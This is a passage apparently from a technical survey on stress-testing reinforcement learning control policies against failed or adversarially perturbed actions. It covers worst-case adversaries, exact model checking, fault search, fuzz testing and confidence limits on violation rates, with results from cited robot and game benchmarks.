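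A violation by the second policy is weaker evidence than a success, because the state may be unfamiliar to that policy too. The well-trained agents in the relay experiments failed for this reason. Trying several competent policies helps, since a single success shows that recovery was possible. The tester should also hand over control when no action has failed. If the second policy falls after 5 percent of those handovers and after 40 percent of handovers that follow a failed action, the handover itself accounts for about 5 of the 40 percentage points and the failed action for the other 35.

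In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety filter can override a learned controller while it is running. As the disturbances grew, the filter intervened more often, and every episode still ended safely, so a violation was still avoidable whenever the filter stepped in. A count of violations would be zero at every disturbance level and would hide the controller's growing reliance on the filter. But because the filter acts before a violation can occur, the experiment doesn't show how often the controller would have recovered without it.

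## Random and worst-case disturbances

Suppose exactly two actions fail in the ten-step walk. If they fail at random steps, an agent following the inner policy falls in 9 of the 45 possible cases, or 20 percent. A worst-case adversary would choose two neighbouring steps, so the agent would always fall.

Tests with random disturbances estimate how often violations will happen under everyday wear, provided the disturbances resemble real ones. A worst-case adversary gives an upper bound on the harm from any disturbance within its limit, however unlikely. This bound can hide differences between policies. Any two failures are fatal under the straight policy, and the worst case is a certain fall under both policies, but with random failures the inner policy falls only a fifth as often as the straight one.

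### Why random noise misses weaknesses

Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a car drives for 100 steps with a drop 50 centimetres to its right, and at each step a steering error shifts it sideways by 1 centimetre. If left and right are equally likely and the policy never corrects its course, the errors typically add up to about 10 centimetres, and the car reaches the drop less than once in two million runs. In the worst case, every error is to the right, and the car reaches the drop after 50 steps.

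Random deviations also partly cancel across motors. If each of 16 motors moves a robot one unit towards or away from danger at random, the total is typically about 4 units, while an adversary can make it 16. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar result for simple programs that sort inputs into categories. To change the answer of a program that takes d numbers as input, random noise must be about √d times as large as a well-chosen perturbation.

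### Limits on the adversary

An adversary without limits could make almost any policy fail. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of applying a force of 10,000 newtons to a 50-kilogram robot, which would reveal nothing useful about its policy. The adversary is usually limited to a maximum deviation at each step, but it can still apply that maximum at every step of the episode.

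Other limits apply to the adversary's attacks over a whole episode. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which deals with false observations, allows attacks on only a few steps, so the adversary must choose when to attack. In *ACReL* (2021), an adversary with a fixed budget tries to push an agent into lava. In one episode, it saved part of its budget until the agent had to pass close to the lava, then used the rest to move the agent right next to it.

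*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) links such a budget to probability. The adversary may multiply the probabilities of harmful chance events, but the product of these factors over an episode can be at most η. The worst expected loss is the average loss in the worst 1/η of episodes without the adversary, a quantity called *conditional value at risk*. In the ten-step walk with a failure probability of 2.5 percent, the agent falls in 0.55 percent of episodes under the inner policy. An adversary with η = 20 can raise this to 11 percent, and it can make a fall certain under the edge policy.

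The disturbance can also be limited in how fast it changes. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that the usual limit allows a strong wind to blow southeast at one step and northwest at the next. In most of their tests, they therefore let the disturbance change by at most a fifth of its maximum size between steps.

Liang and colleagues found that an extra restriction on their adversary could make its attacks more harmful, even though it cannot make the true worst case worse. Their adversary was a trained program, which finds a strong attack more easily when it has fewer options, and a steady push in one direction is hard to resist. A test with a trained adversary therefore shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*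 (2026), which also studies false observations, addresses this limitation by training far more attackers than earlier work and reporting the lowest return across three types of attack.

### Attacks that plan ahead

Most research on attacks concerns observations rather than actions, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An early study of action attacks, *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019), compares a one-step attack with a look-ahead attack. The one-step attack has the same budget at every step and picks the change to the action that does the most harm if no other changes follow. The look-ahead attack simulates several steps and divides the same total budget unevenly between them.

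In a spacecraft-landing game, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return when the budget was small. With a larger budget, both attacks lowered it, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. The gap between them shrank as the budget grew further, because both approached the most damage they could do.

The inner policy shows why planning helps an attacker. No single failure makes the agent fall, so an attacker that looks only one step ahead and cares only about falls has no reason to cause a first failure. An attacker that looks two steps ahead can see that a second failure straight afterwards would be fatal. Planning also keeps the attacker from spending its budget on deviations that do little harm.

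In one episode, the spacecraft had already landed when the attack lifted it off again and made it hover, which used up fuel. This lowered the return without causing a crash.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that attacking actions has a disadvantage compared with attacking observations, because the policy still observes the true state and tends to correct the deviation at the next step. In one of their tasks, policies that often chose the largest or smallest possible action were the hardest to attack, but such on-off control can wear out machinery.

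### A policy's value under its own worst adversary

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues calculate the return a policy would earn against the most harmful adversary. The adversary changes the policy's chosen action a to a + δ, where no component of δ can exceed ε in size. On an action scale from −1 to 1, they set ε to 0.15 for the four-legged Ant robot and to 0.2 for most other robots.

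The calculation uses a *Bellman operator*, a rule that turns one estimate of Q(s, a) into a better one. Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if action a takes effect in state s and the adversary may interfere at every later step. The new estimate is

R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)] ],

where R is the reward, the outer average is over the next state s′, and the inner average is over the actions a′ that the policy chooses there. Without the minimum, and with δ = 0, this is the standard rule for valuing a policy. The minimum stands outside the inner average, so the adversary knows the policy but not the outcome of its random choices.

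Suppose a car's policy chooses a steering command of 0.5 in the next state, where any executed command below 0.4 is worth −100 and any other is worth 10. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the standard rule gives 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. With ε = 0.2, the adversary can reduce the command to 0.3, so the new rule gives 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98. If the policy chose 0.7 instead, both rules would give 10.9, because its local margin of 0.3 would exceed ε.

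Nie and colleagues prove that repeating the calculation from any starting estimate leads to the policy's value against its own worst adversary. If two estimates of Q differ by at most D for every state and action, then for any given δ, their averages over the policy's actions also differ by at most D. The minima over δ differ by at most D too, because the δ that is worst under one estimate gives a value at most D higher under the other. Multiplying by γ then reduces the largest difference to at most γD, so repeated rounds bring all starting estimates to the same values. With γ = 0.99, the difference falls below 1 percent of D after 459 rounds.

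### Five tests of the same policies

The experiments compare five conditions:

- **Clean:** no perturbation.
- **Random:** each component of δ takes a random value between −ε and ε.
- **Largest random:** each component is either −ε or ε, at random.
- **One-step:** δ minimises the ordinary Q-value, which assumes that no perturbations follow.
- **Planned:** δ minimises the Q-value from the new rule, which takes later perturbations into account.

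For the last two, Nie and colleagues trained separate Q-functions for each policy. The table gives average returns for policies trained with PPO. Walker2d has two legs and Hopper has one.

| Robot | Clean | Random | Largest random | One-step | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Hopper | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1551 | 1473 |

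Random noise reduces the Walker2d policy's return by about 1 percent, which is less than the statistical uncertainty. Planned perturbations within the same limit reduce it by 69 percent. A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that errors of this size have almost no effect on the policy.

Most of the adversary's damage comes from choosing the direction of each deviation to suit the state, rather than from using larger deviations. In the "largest random" condition, every component has the maximum size, yet Walker2d loses only 8 percent. Planning ahead makes a large further difference for Walker2d and Ant, but hardly any for Hopper.

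These figures do not measure how often the robots fell. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) describes a version of the task in which the reward at each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus penalties for effort and impacts. Under that reward, a robot that fell and ended its episode almost at once would score about zero. Ant's average of −114 therefore suggests that its episodes continued while it lost points, perhaps by straining its motors or moving backwards.

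An adversary in a safety test should aim to cause safety violations rather than to lower the policy's reward. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to make a simulated four-legged robot fall by penalising the adversary for every step on which the robot had not failed. They chose this objective because walking rewards depend largely on keeping the right speed, so minimising them need not cause a fall. The adversary could push the robot with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, but at first only towards one side, and it learned to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues then trained the robot's policy further against these pushes and let a new adversary push towards either side. The new adversary also made the robot fall, and tended to push towards the side that the first could not.

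### Training against the worst adversary

Nie and colleagues also use their rule to train policies. The program learns two estimates of each action's value, the usual one and one under the worst perturbations. It then adjusts the policy to improve a weighted average of the two, with 40 to 60 percent of the weight on each. The next table compares the resulting returns under planned perturbations.

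| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | −114 | 1319 | 1473 |
| With random action noise | 58 | 899 | 1773 |
| With ordinary Q-values in place of worst-case ones | −40 | 1415 | 1852 |
| With worst-case values | 523 | 1936 | 2575 |

Training with worst-case values gave the best results on all three robots, and returns without perturbations were 6 to 9 percent higher than with standard PPO. Training with random noise was less reliable. On Walker2d, it produced a lower return under planned perturbations than standard training did, though the gap is about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

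The method also works with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. With TD3, updates that improve the return without perturbations can conflict with updates that improve the worst case, so the method removes from each update the part that opposes the other. Training TD3 with worst-case values raised Ant's return under planned perturbations from 719 to 2853 with this correction, and to 2127 without it.

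Nie and colleagues then varied the strength of the perturbations for Walker2d policies trained with TD3. Without perturbations, the standard policy had a return of 3953 and the robust policy, trained with ε = 0.2, had a return of 4725.

| ε in the test | Standard policy, random | Standard policy, planned | Robust policy, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3947 | 2492 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 3925 | 740 | 1172 |
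| 0.3 | 3763 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 3465 | 95 | 351 |

At ε = 0.4, the standard policy loses 12 percent of its return under random noise and 98 percent under planned perturbations. The robust policy does better at every strength, but it still loses three quarters of its return at the strength used in its training.

In a maze, the standard TD3 policy steered a ball close to the walls, while the robust policy kept the ball farther away. The two resemble the edge and inner policies, but the maze experiment did not count collisions.

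The extra calculations slowed training. For the same number of steps, training on Walker2d took 3.05 hours instead of 1.60 with PPO, and 5.41 instead of 1.87 with TD3. With PPO, the new method needed fewer steps to reach the standard method's clean return, so it reached that return slightly sooner on Walker2d, but on Ant it still took 2.35 hours instead of 1.75.

The method covers only continuous actions, such as torques, and assumes that the maximum perturbation stays the same throughout an episode. The convergence proof also assumes exact calculations, whereas the experiments use neural networks and an approximate search for the worst δ. Above all, the results cover only return. The rule could be applied to safety by using the earlier undiscounted reward, which is 1 for an episode without a violation. The convergence proof would not cover this case because it requires γ < 1, but for episodes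 of H steps, an exact calculation would still finish after H rounds.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main objection to worst-case tests is that real faults are not planned or timed to do the most harm. If nobody is attacking the machine, a policy designed to withstand an attacker may perform worse without any benefit.

Several studies report that agents prepared for adversarial disturbances can be too cautious. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests agents that assume the worst about their possibly false observations, and finds that they can be overly cautious when there is no attacker. Shi and colleagues warn that too many adversarial examples in training can make a walking robot over-conservative.

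Worst-case tests can favour policies that do much worse under random noise. Nie and colleagues trained policies alongside an adversary, using the 2019 definitions of Tessler and colleagues. On Walker2d, these policies scored 1070 under planned perturbations and 2571 under random noise, while standard TD3 scored 740 and 3925. On Ant, training alongside the adversary didn't help even in the worst case, and the return without perturbations fell from 5548 to 705.

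Rare combinations of faults occur if a machine runs for long enough. If one action in a thousand fails, a robot following the inner policy falls in about one walk in 110,000. But if a hundred robots each made the walk a hundred times a day, one would fall about every eleven days.

This reply is convincing only when a few faults can cause a violation. If the drop in the steering example were a metre away, the car would reach it only if all 100 errors were to the right. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is about one in 10³⁰, so it would never happen in any fleet.

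A stronger reply is that real faults are often correlated. A misaligned wheel can push the car to the right at every step, as the worst-case adversary would. Errors from a stuck actuator also persist, so they do not cancel out as independent noise does.

Otomo and colleagues tested faults of this kind by multiplying each joint's torque by a factor that stayed constant over time. They searched for the factors that lowered the return most. When the torques could be wrong by 30 percent or more, the Ant robot's return dropped significantly, and at 50 percent the robot tended to fall over. The most harmful factors strongly affected three legs and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the robot. A simulated humanoid was barely affected even at 50 percent, so constant errors are not always dangerous. A single miscalibrated robot would also be unlikely to have the worst combination of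 factors, which the search selected for.

Disturbances that are correlated over time can also defeat policies trained for the worst case. Liang and colleagues observed this in a robot trained to withstand observation errors that could change freely at each step. The robot tended to fall to one side when the errors changed only gradually. *TCRL* (2026) addresses similar gradual errors with a training method that limits safety costs as well as preserving return.

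If a machine's actuators may stick, a tester can limit the adversary to choosing which joint sticks, at what angle and when. With eight joints, five angles and 100 starting times, this gives 4,000 cases, few enough to simulate all of them. If any case ends in a violation, the policy is not safe against this fault. If all the cases are about equally likely, the share that end in a violation estimates the probability of a violation when an actuator sticks.

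## Finding violations and estimating how often they occur

A tester can simulate all 4,000 ways for an actuator to stick, but if each action can fail independently, the combinations soon become too many to list. Ten steps allow 1,024 patterns of working and failed actions, and 100 steps allow more than 10³⁰. Of the methods that avoid listing them, the most demanding computes the exact probability of a violation from a complete model of the environment, while the least demanding estimates it, with a margin of error, by running episodes and counting violations.

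### Exact probabilities from a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make. The policy, the environment and the failures together form a *Markov chain*, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to each other one. Failed actions enter it through the mixed transition probabilities introduced earlier. For the inner policy in the ten-step walk, with a failure probability of 2.5 percent, the chain has three states:

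| From | To inner row | To edge row | To fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner row | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Edge row | 0.975 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that starts in the inner row has a 0.55 percent chance of being in the fallen state after ten steps, as calculated earlier. This figure has no sampling error because it does not come from simulated episodes. Programs called *probabilistic model checkers* do the same calculation for chains with many thousands of states.

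The tool COOL-MC builds such a chain for a trained neural network policy. It starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action there, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. A model checker then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. An early example was a frozen lake like the one in Gymnasium. Since slips on the ice can count as replaced actions, repeating the calculation for different slip probabilities gives an exact violation curve.

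In a larger example, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a policy for maintaining three bridges. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Every year, the policy chooses between no work, minor work, major work and replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. Under this policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55 percent. Under the best possible policy it is zero, so the risk comes from this policy's choices rather than the task.

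These results are exact only for the model, and Gross made up its deterioration rates. The 3.55 percent also comes from random deterioration, not from failed actions. To include cancelled repairs, for example, one would mix the transition probabilities for repairing a bridge with those for doing nothing. COOL-MC can also replace one action with another wherever the policy chooses the first, and then recalculate. This amounts to a permanent failure of the replaced action.

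Exact calculation can detect differences that sampling would miss. When Gross gave the policy only a rough grade for the first bridge instead of its exact rating, the failure probability changed from 3.547 to 3.542 percent. Detecting that difference by simulation would take around 200 million episodes for each version. More worryingly, making the policy act as if it were always in the last four years of the plan raised the failure probability to 7.5 percent. The policy apparently neglects maintenance towards the end because bridge failures after year 20 don't count.

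The main limit is the number of states. The full bridge model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for the trained policy has 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. But each additional bridge multiplies the combinations of ratings by ten, so ten bridges would have ten billion combinations. Action failures add to the problem because they take the agent to states that the policy would normally avoid. If any action could replace any other, the chain would include every state that any policy can reach. COOL-MC also requires discrete states and actions, which rules out most robots unless their joint angles and torques are rounded to discrete values.

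### Which violations were avoidable

The probabilities of failures are often unknown. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, use models that list the possible outcomes of each action without saying how likely they are. This is enough to find violations and to separate those that the policy could have avoided from those it could not. A car that accelerates towards a wall could have done something else, whereas a car hit by a flying object perhaps could not. The method has three steps:

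1. Simulate the policy. When an action has several possible outcomes, follow the one that seems closest to an unsafe state, looking further ahead if there is a tie. Continue until a violation occurs.
2. For states along this run, search for another policy that avoids violations from there whatever the outcomes. If there is one, the violation was still avoidable in that state.
3. Work backwards through the run to find the decision that could lead from a state where such a policy exists to one where none does.

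Jain and colleagues call this decision a *fault*. It is a mistake by the policy, unlike the execution faults described earlier. If a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall, the crash was avoidable at the corner too, but the fault is the decision to accelerate. The earlier control test, in which a second policy takes over after a failed action, has a similar purpose, but a full search is more conclusive because it can also prove that no policy could have prevented the violation.

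In one benchmark, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, but its attempts to accelerate or brake can fail. Across all benchmarks, the search found at least one fault in 86 percent of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. Jain and colleagues chose policies known to be unsafe, so this figure doesn't measure how often trained policies make such mistakes. The other 14 percent of unsafe runs may also have been avoidable, since a search can run out of time or memory.

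Without probabilities, the analysis has to allow for failures at every step, so it can miss bad decisions. In the ten-step walk, any agent that starts in the inner row falls if its first two actions fail. Every fall would therefore count as unavoidable, even if the agent had walked down to the edge row for no reason.

One remedy is to limit the number of failures and include the number remaining in the state. With one failure allowed, an agent can still guarantee its safety from the inner row but not from the edge row, so stepping down to the edge row counts as a fault.

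### Starting near danger

Searching for a safe alternative requires a model that lists every outcome, but the method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) needs only a simulator that shows whether a run has reached the goal or an unsafe state. It looks for *boundary states*, viable states where some action can make a violation unavoidable. These are the states in the critical pairs described earlier.

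The search does not involve the trained policy. It works like someone exploring a maze:

1. From the current state, try an action and move to the resulting state.
2. If that state is unsafe, go back one step and try another action.
3. If every action in a state has failed to lead anywhere new and safe, mark the state as explored and go back another step.
4. Stop on reaching the goal. The states on the successful route form the *reference run*.
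5. Label each state on the reference run from which the search had to turn back as a boundary state.

In the paper's example, the search goes from state 0 to state 1, tries action a, and explores states 2 to 5 without reaching the goal. It returns to state 1, takes action b, and continues through state 6 to state 7. There it tries action a again and visits states 8 and 9, but this also fails, so it takes action b and reaches the goal. The reference run is therefore 0, 1, 6, 7 and the goal, and its boundary states are 1 and 7.

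If actions have random outcomes, the search repeats each one. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions. For an outcome with a 10 percent chance and a confidence of 90 percent, this is 22. For an action failure with a 2.5 percent chance, it is 91, in every state the search visits.

The search can also raise false alarms. It never enters the same state twice, so it marks a harmless dead end as explored if the only way out is back the way it came. The state before the dead end then looks like a boundary state. This was hardly a problem in the experiments with the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, because the search used only actions that move the player to the right.

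Tappler and colleagues use the boundary states in three sets of tests. The simplest replays the reference run up to each boundary state and then lets the trained policy take over for 40 steps. The second hands over control slightly earlier or later. The third goes back k steps from each boundary state and forces every sequence of k actions before handing over, which amounts to k failed actions in a row at the most dangerous points of the level. The number of tests grows quickly with k. With five actions and k = 3, there are 125 sequences for each boundary state.

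Every agent tested on the game's first level committed violations in all three test sets. In the simplest set, the agent with the fewest available actions lost a life in about 10 percent of the tests, compared with about 38 percent for the agent with the most. Handing control to the agent slightly earlier or later revealed violations at two boundary states where the simplest tests had found none. The agents did best at the early boundary states, which they had encountered most often in training. On the second level, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several boundary states. The reference run passes through each of these states and still reaches the goal, so the failures suggest that the agent recovers poorly, not that failure was unavoidable.

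The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster. The 38 percent figure applies only when the agent is already at a boundary state, and it counts each boundary state equally, so it is not the violation rate in normal play. Estimating the overall rate also requires knowing how often the agent reaches each dangerous state. For example, if failed actions brought the agent to a boundary state in one episode in a thousand, and it then lost a life 38 percent of the time, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to the violation rate.

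### Fuzz testing

*Fuzz testing* comes from software engineering. A program generates many unusual inputs and keeps those that cause failures. For trained policies, the input is usually the starting situation, such as the shape of the ground or the positions of other cars. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with plain random testing, giving them 12 hours each on three tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. CARLA is a driving simulator. The table gives the number of distinct crashes found, averaged over five repetitions.

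| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler tasks. Several of the sophisticated methods take so long to choose each test that they run far fewer tests. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 tests, while random testing ran about 445,000. Guiding the choice of tests helped more in CARLA, where each simulation is slow and the situation has dozens of adjustable features. Results in CARLA still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 percent of the average for MDPFuzz.

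A method can also find many crashes that are versions of the same one. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car had moved, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so combining methods should reveal more crashes.

"Crash" has a broad meaning in this comparison. In MountainCar it means failing to reach the top in time, which isn't dangerous, and in CARLA it includes arriving late. BipedalWalker is the only environment where every crash involves a fall. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, very reliable policy completed the same task, which excluded impossible situations.

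Fuzzing is good at finding violations but misleading about how common they are. In CARLA, 15 percent of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a counted crash, compared with 6.6 percent of random tests. The random figure is the better estimate for ordinary driving, because MDPFuzz deliberately searches for situations that lead to crashes. None of these methods made actions fail, but a fuzzer could vary the timing of failures just as it varies the starting situation.

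### What a series of safe episodes proves

Estimating a violation rate by sampling requires no model and no access to the policy's inner workings. The tester runs N independent episodes with the chosen disturbance and counts the violations. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence,

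p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a policy completes 100 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 such episodes, the limit falls to about 0.03 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the limit is about 2.3/N, where N is the number of episodes.

If violations occur, the *Clopper–Pearson* method gives an upper limit in the same way, by finding the rate at which so few violations would be just unlikely enough to rule out higher rates. The table from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how many episodes are needed to establish with 90 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent.

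| Violations seen | Episodes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

GS and colleagues suggest saving time by running more episodes only if the early results are promising. This weakens the guarantee unless the tester corrects for it. A policy with a true violation rate of exactly 5 percent has a 9.9 percent chance of completing 45 episodes without a violation. If a tester who sees one violation extends the test to 77 episodes and accepts the policy if no more occur, the chance of passing rises to 14.5 percent, above the 10 percent that the stated confidence allows. The tester should fix the number of episodes in advance or use stricter limits at each stage.

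The same method shows how many episodes it takes to tell the straight policy from the inner policy. In 1,000 episodes with 2.5 percent of actions failing, one would expect about 25 falls under the straight policy and 5 or 6 under the inner one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true fall rate is 1.6 to 3.7 percent with 25 falls and 0.2 to 1.2 percent with 5, so the intervals don't overlap. In 100 episodes, the straight policy would typically produce two or three falls and the inner policy one or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

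Sampling takes many episodes when violations are rare. If only one action in a thousand fails, the inner policy leads to a fall in about one episode in 110,000. Confirming by sampling alone that the rate is no higher would take about 330,000 episodes, even if none ended in a fall.

### Pass or fail under noise

CORE-RL is a test procedure for buyers who receive a policy from a supplier and cannot look inside it. The buyer adds noise to the policy's observations and to its actions, each at 0, 5 or 10 percent of the full range, which gives nine combinations. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each combination. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or breaks the safety limit. The policy passes at a noise setting if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is at most 5 percent.

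Testing nine settings gives nine chances of a wrong limit. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed 10 percent chance of error equally among the nine limits, which gives each about 1.1 percent. All nine limits then hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

GS and colleagues tested three simulated robots. Ant must walk without exceeding a speed limit, and Car and Point must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained one policy per robot with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO optimise only reward, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also penalise unsafe behaviour. Without noise, only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The PPO policy for Car completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but broke the safety limit in 19.5 percent of them.

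The next table gives upper limits on the failure rate for the TRPO-Lagrangian policies when only the actions have Gaussian noise.

| Robot | No noise | 5% action noise | 10% action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.0%, pass | 13.9%, fail | 37.1%, fail |
| Car | 5.1%, fail | 4.9%, pass | 4.8%, pass |
| Point | 3.3%, pass | 3.5%, pass | 3.4%, pass |

Action noise clearly changed the decision for Ant. Car's apparent improvement under noise is almost certainly due to chance. Its observed failure rates were 4.60, 4.44 and 4.35 percent, and two more sets of 10,000 episodes without noise gave 4.59 and 4.81 percent. With uniform noise instead, Car failed at all three strengths, once with an upper limit of 5.01 percent. When a policy is this close to the threshold, its failure rate is more useful to a buyer than the verdict.

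GS and colleagues also describe the Car policy as unreliable under delayed actions, but it passed at all six settings with a delay of two or five steps in their results. Its average reward fell from about 23 to 19 at the longest delay, so the delay affected task performance more than safety.

Noisy observations caused far more failures than noisy actions. With 5 percent observation noise and no action noise, the same policies failed in 92 percent of episodes on Ant, 74 percent on Car and 39 percent on Point. This fits the earlier point that a policy can correct for a disturbed action at the next step only if it observes the true state.

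A single failure rate does not show whether a disturbed policy is dangerous or merely useless. The results for Ant under action noise illustrate both possibilities:

| Policy | Action noise | Task failures | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 25.5% | 47.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10% | 76.7% | 0.05% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.8% | 0% |
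| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 13.0% | 0.08% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10% | 36.0% | 0% |

With 10 percent noise, most of the PPO-Lagrangian policy's episodes ended early, so the robot had little opportunity to walk too fast. The noise would therefore appear to make the policy safe if the tester counted only speed violations. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test under noise, but almost never because of its speed. If an early ending means that the robot fell, and a fall could injure someone, the tester should count falls as violations too.

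The definition of a violation also affects which policies pass. GS and colleagues add up a safety cost over each episode and count a violation only if the total exceeds 100. In a version of the test with small adversarial perturbations, the upper limit on the violation rate for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Point averaged 3.3 percent. It rose to 47.5 percent when they lowered the allowed cost to 25, the limit used in training. If the agent must never enter a given unsafe state, the allowed cost would have to be zero.

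A confidence limit on average reward can be correct but too loose to help a buyer. The Car policy earned an average reward of about 23 without noise, but the lower confidence limit on its true average was −277. The formula for this limit depends on the range of possible rewards, which here is apparently 20,000 points. Limits on violation rates avoid this problem because each episode either has a violation or doesn't, so the range is only 0 to 1.

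### Reporting a disturbed test

A test with disturbances is useful to others only if they can tell what was disturbed and how the policy failed. The table shows a minimal report for a hypothetical test of the inner policy.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault model | each action may fail, independently of the others, and become a move towards the drop |
| Strength | 2.5% of actions, in episodes of ten steps |
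| Starting state | inner row, before any failure |
| Task success | 9.5 of 10 cells covered on average, against 10 in the clean test |
| Violations | 5 falls in 1,000 episodes, against 0 in 1,000 clean ones |
| 95% confidence limits | 0.2% to 1.2% disturbed, at most 0.3% clean |

The fault model should specify whether failures are independent or persist, because the inner policy's advantage almost disappears if each failure lasts for two steps. The starting states determine whether the violation rate applies to whole episodes or only to episodes that begin in danger, as in the *Super Mario Bros.* tests. If the simulator is available, the tester should also save the random numbers used in each run that produces a violation, so that someone else can replay the run and look for the decision that caused the violation.

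## What tests on robots and other trained agents have found

Published tests give conflicting results on how sensitive policies are to disturbed actions. In an early benchmark, policies coped better with disturbed actions than with faulty observations. In a later study of robot arms, policies were more sensitive to disturbances in actions than in any other channel, but a larger study in 2026 again found the opposite. Nearly all of these tests measure lost performance rather than safety violations.

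### Balancing a pole under five patterns of disturbance

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used four reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that balance a pole on a cart. PPO and SAC are standard algorithms, while RARL and RAP are meant to produce robust policies. RARL trains the policy against an adversary that pushes the system, and RAP trains it against a population of such adversaries.

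The tests disturbed one channel at a time. An extra force on the cart changed the action, errors in the measured positions and speeds changed the observation, and taps on the top of the pole changed the dynamics. Each disturbance followed one of five patterns: white noise, a step that starts early and stays, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave, or a triangle wave. Each test ran 25 episodes of up to 250 time steps.

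Glossop and colleagues conclude that the policies were more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or dynamics. PPO, for example, kept an almost perfect score under a constant extra force of up to about 5 newtons, while sawtooth and triangle errors in the observations soon brought every policy's score close to zero. RARL and RAP did no better overall than PPO.

The conclusion does not hold for every pattern of disturbance. Under white noise, all four policies coped well with both disturbed actions and disturbed observations. Impulses reversed the order. Even a very large impulse in the observations had no significant effect, while a strong enough impulse on the cart made the policies fail to balance the pole, probably because the cart keeps moving after a two-step push, whereas a sensor error of that length is soon over.

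The score can also be higher for a policy that drops the pole than for one that keeps it up. Each step earns between 0 and 1, depending on how close the cart and pole are to their target, and the episode's score is the average over the steps that took place. If the pole falls after 20 steps that averaged 0.8, the episode scores 0.8, while a policy that keeps the pole up for all 250 steps, but a little off centre, might score only 0.6. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, reports this problem in an earlier version of the experiments, where SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly.

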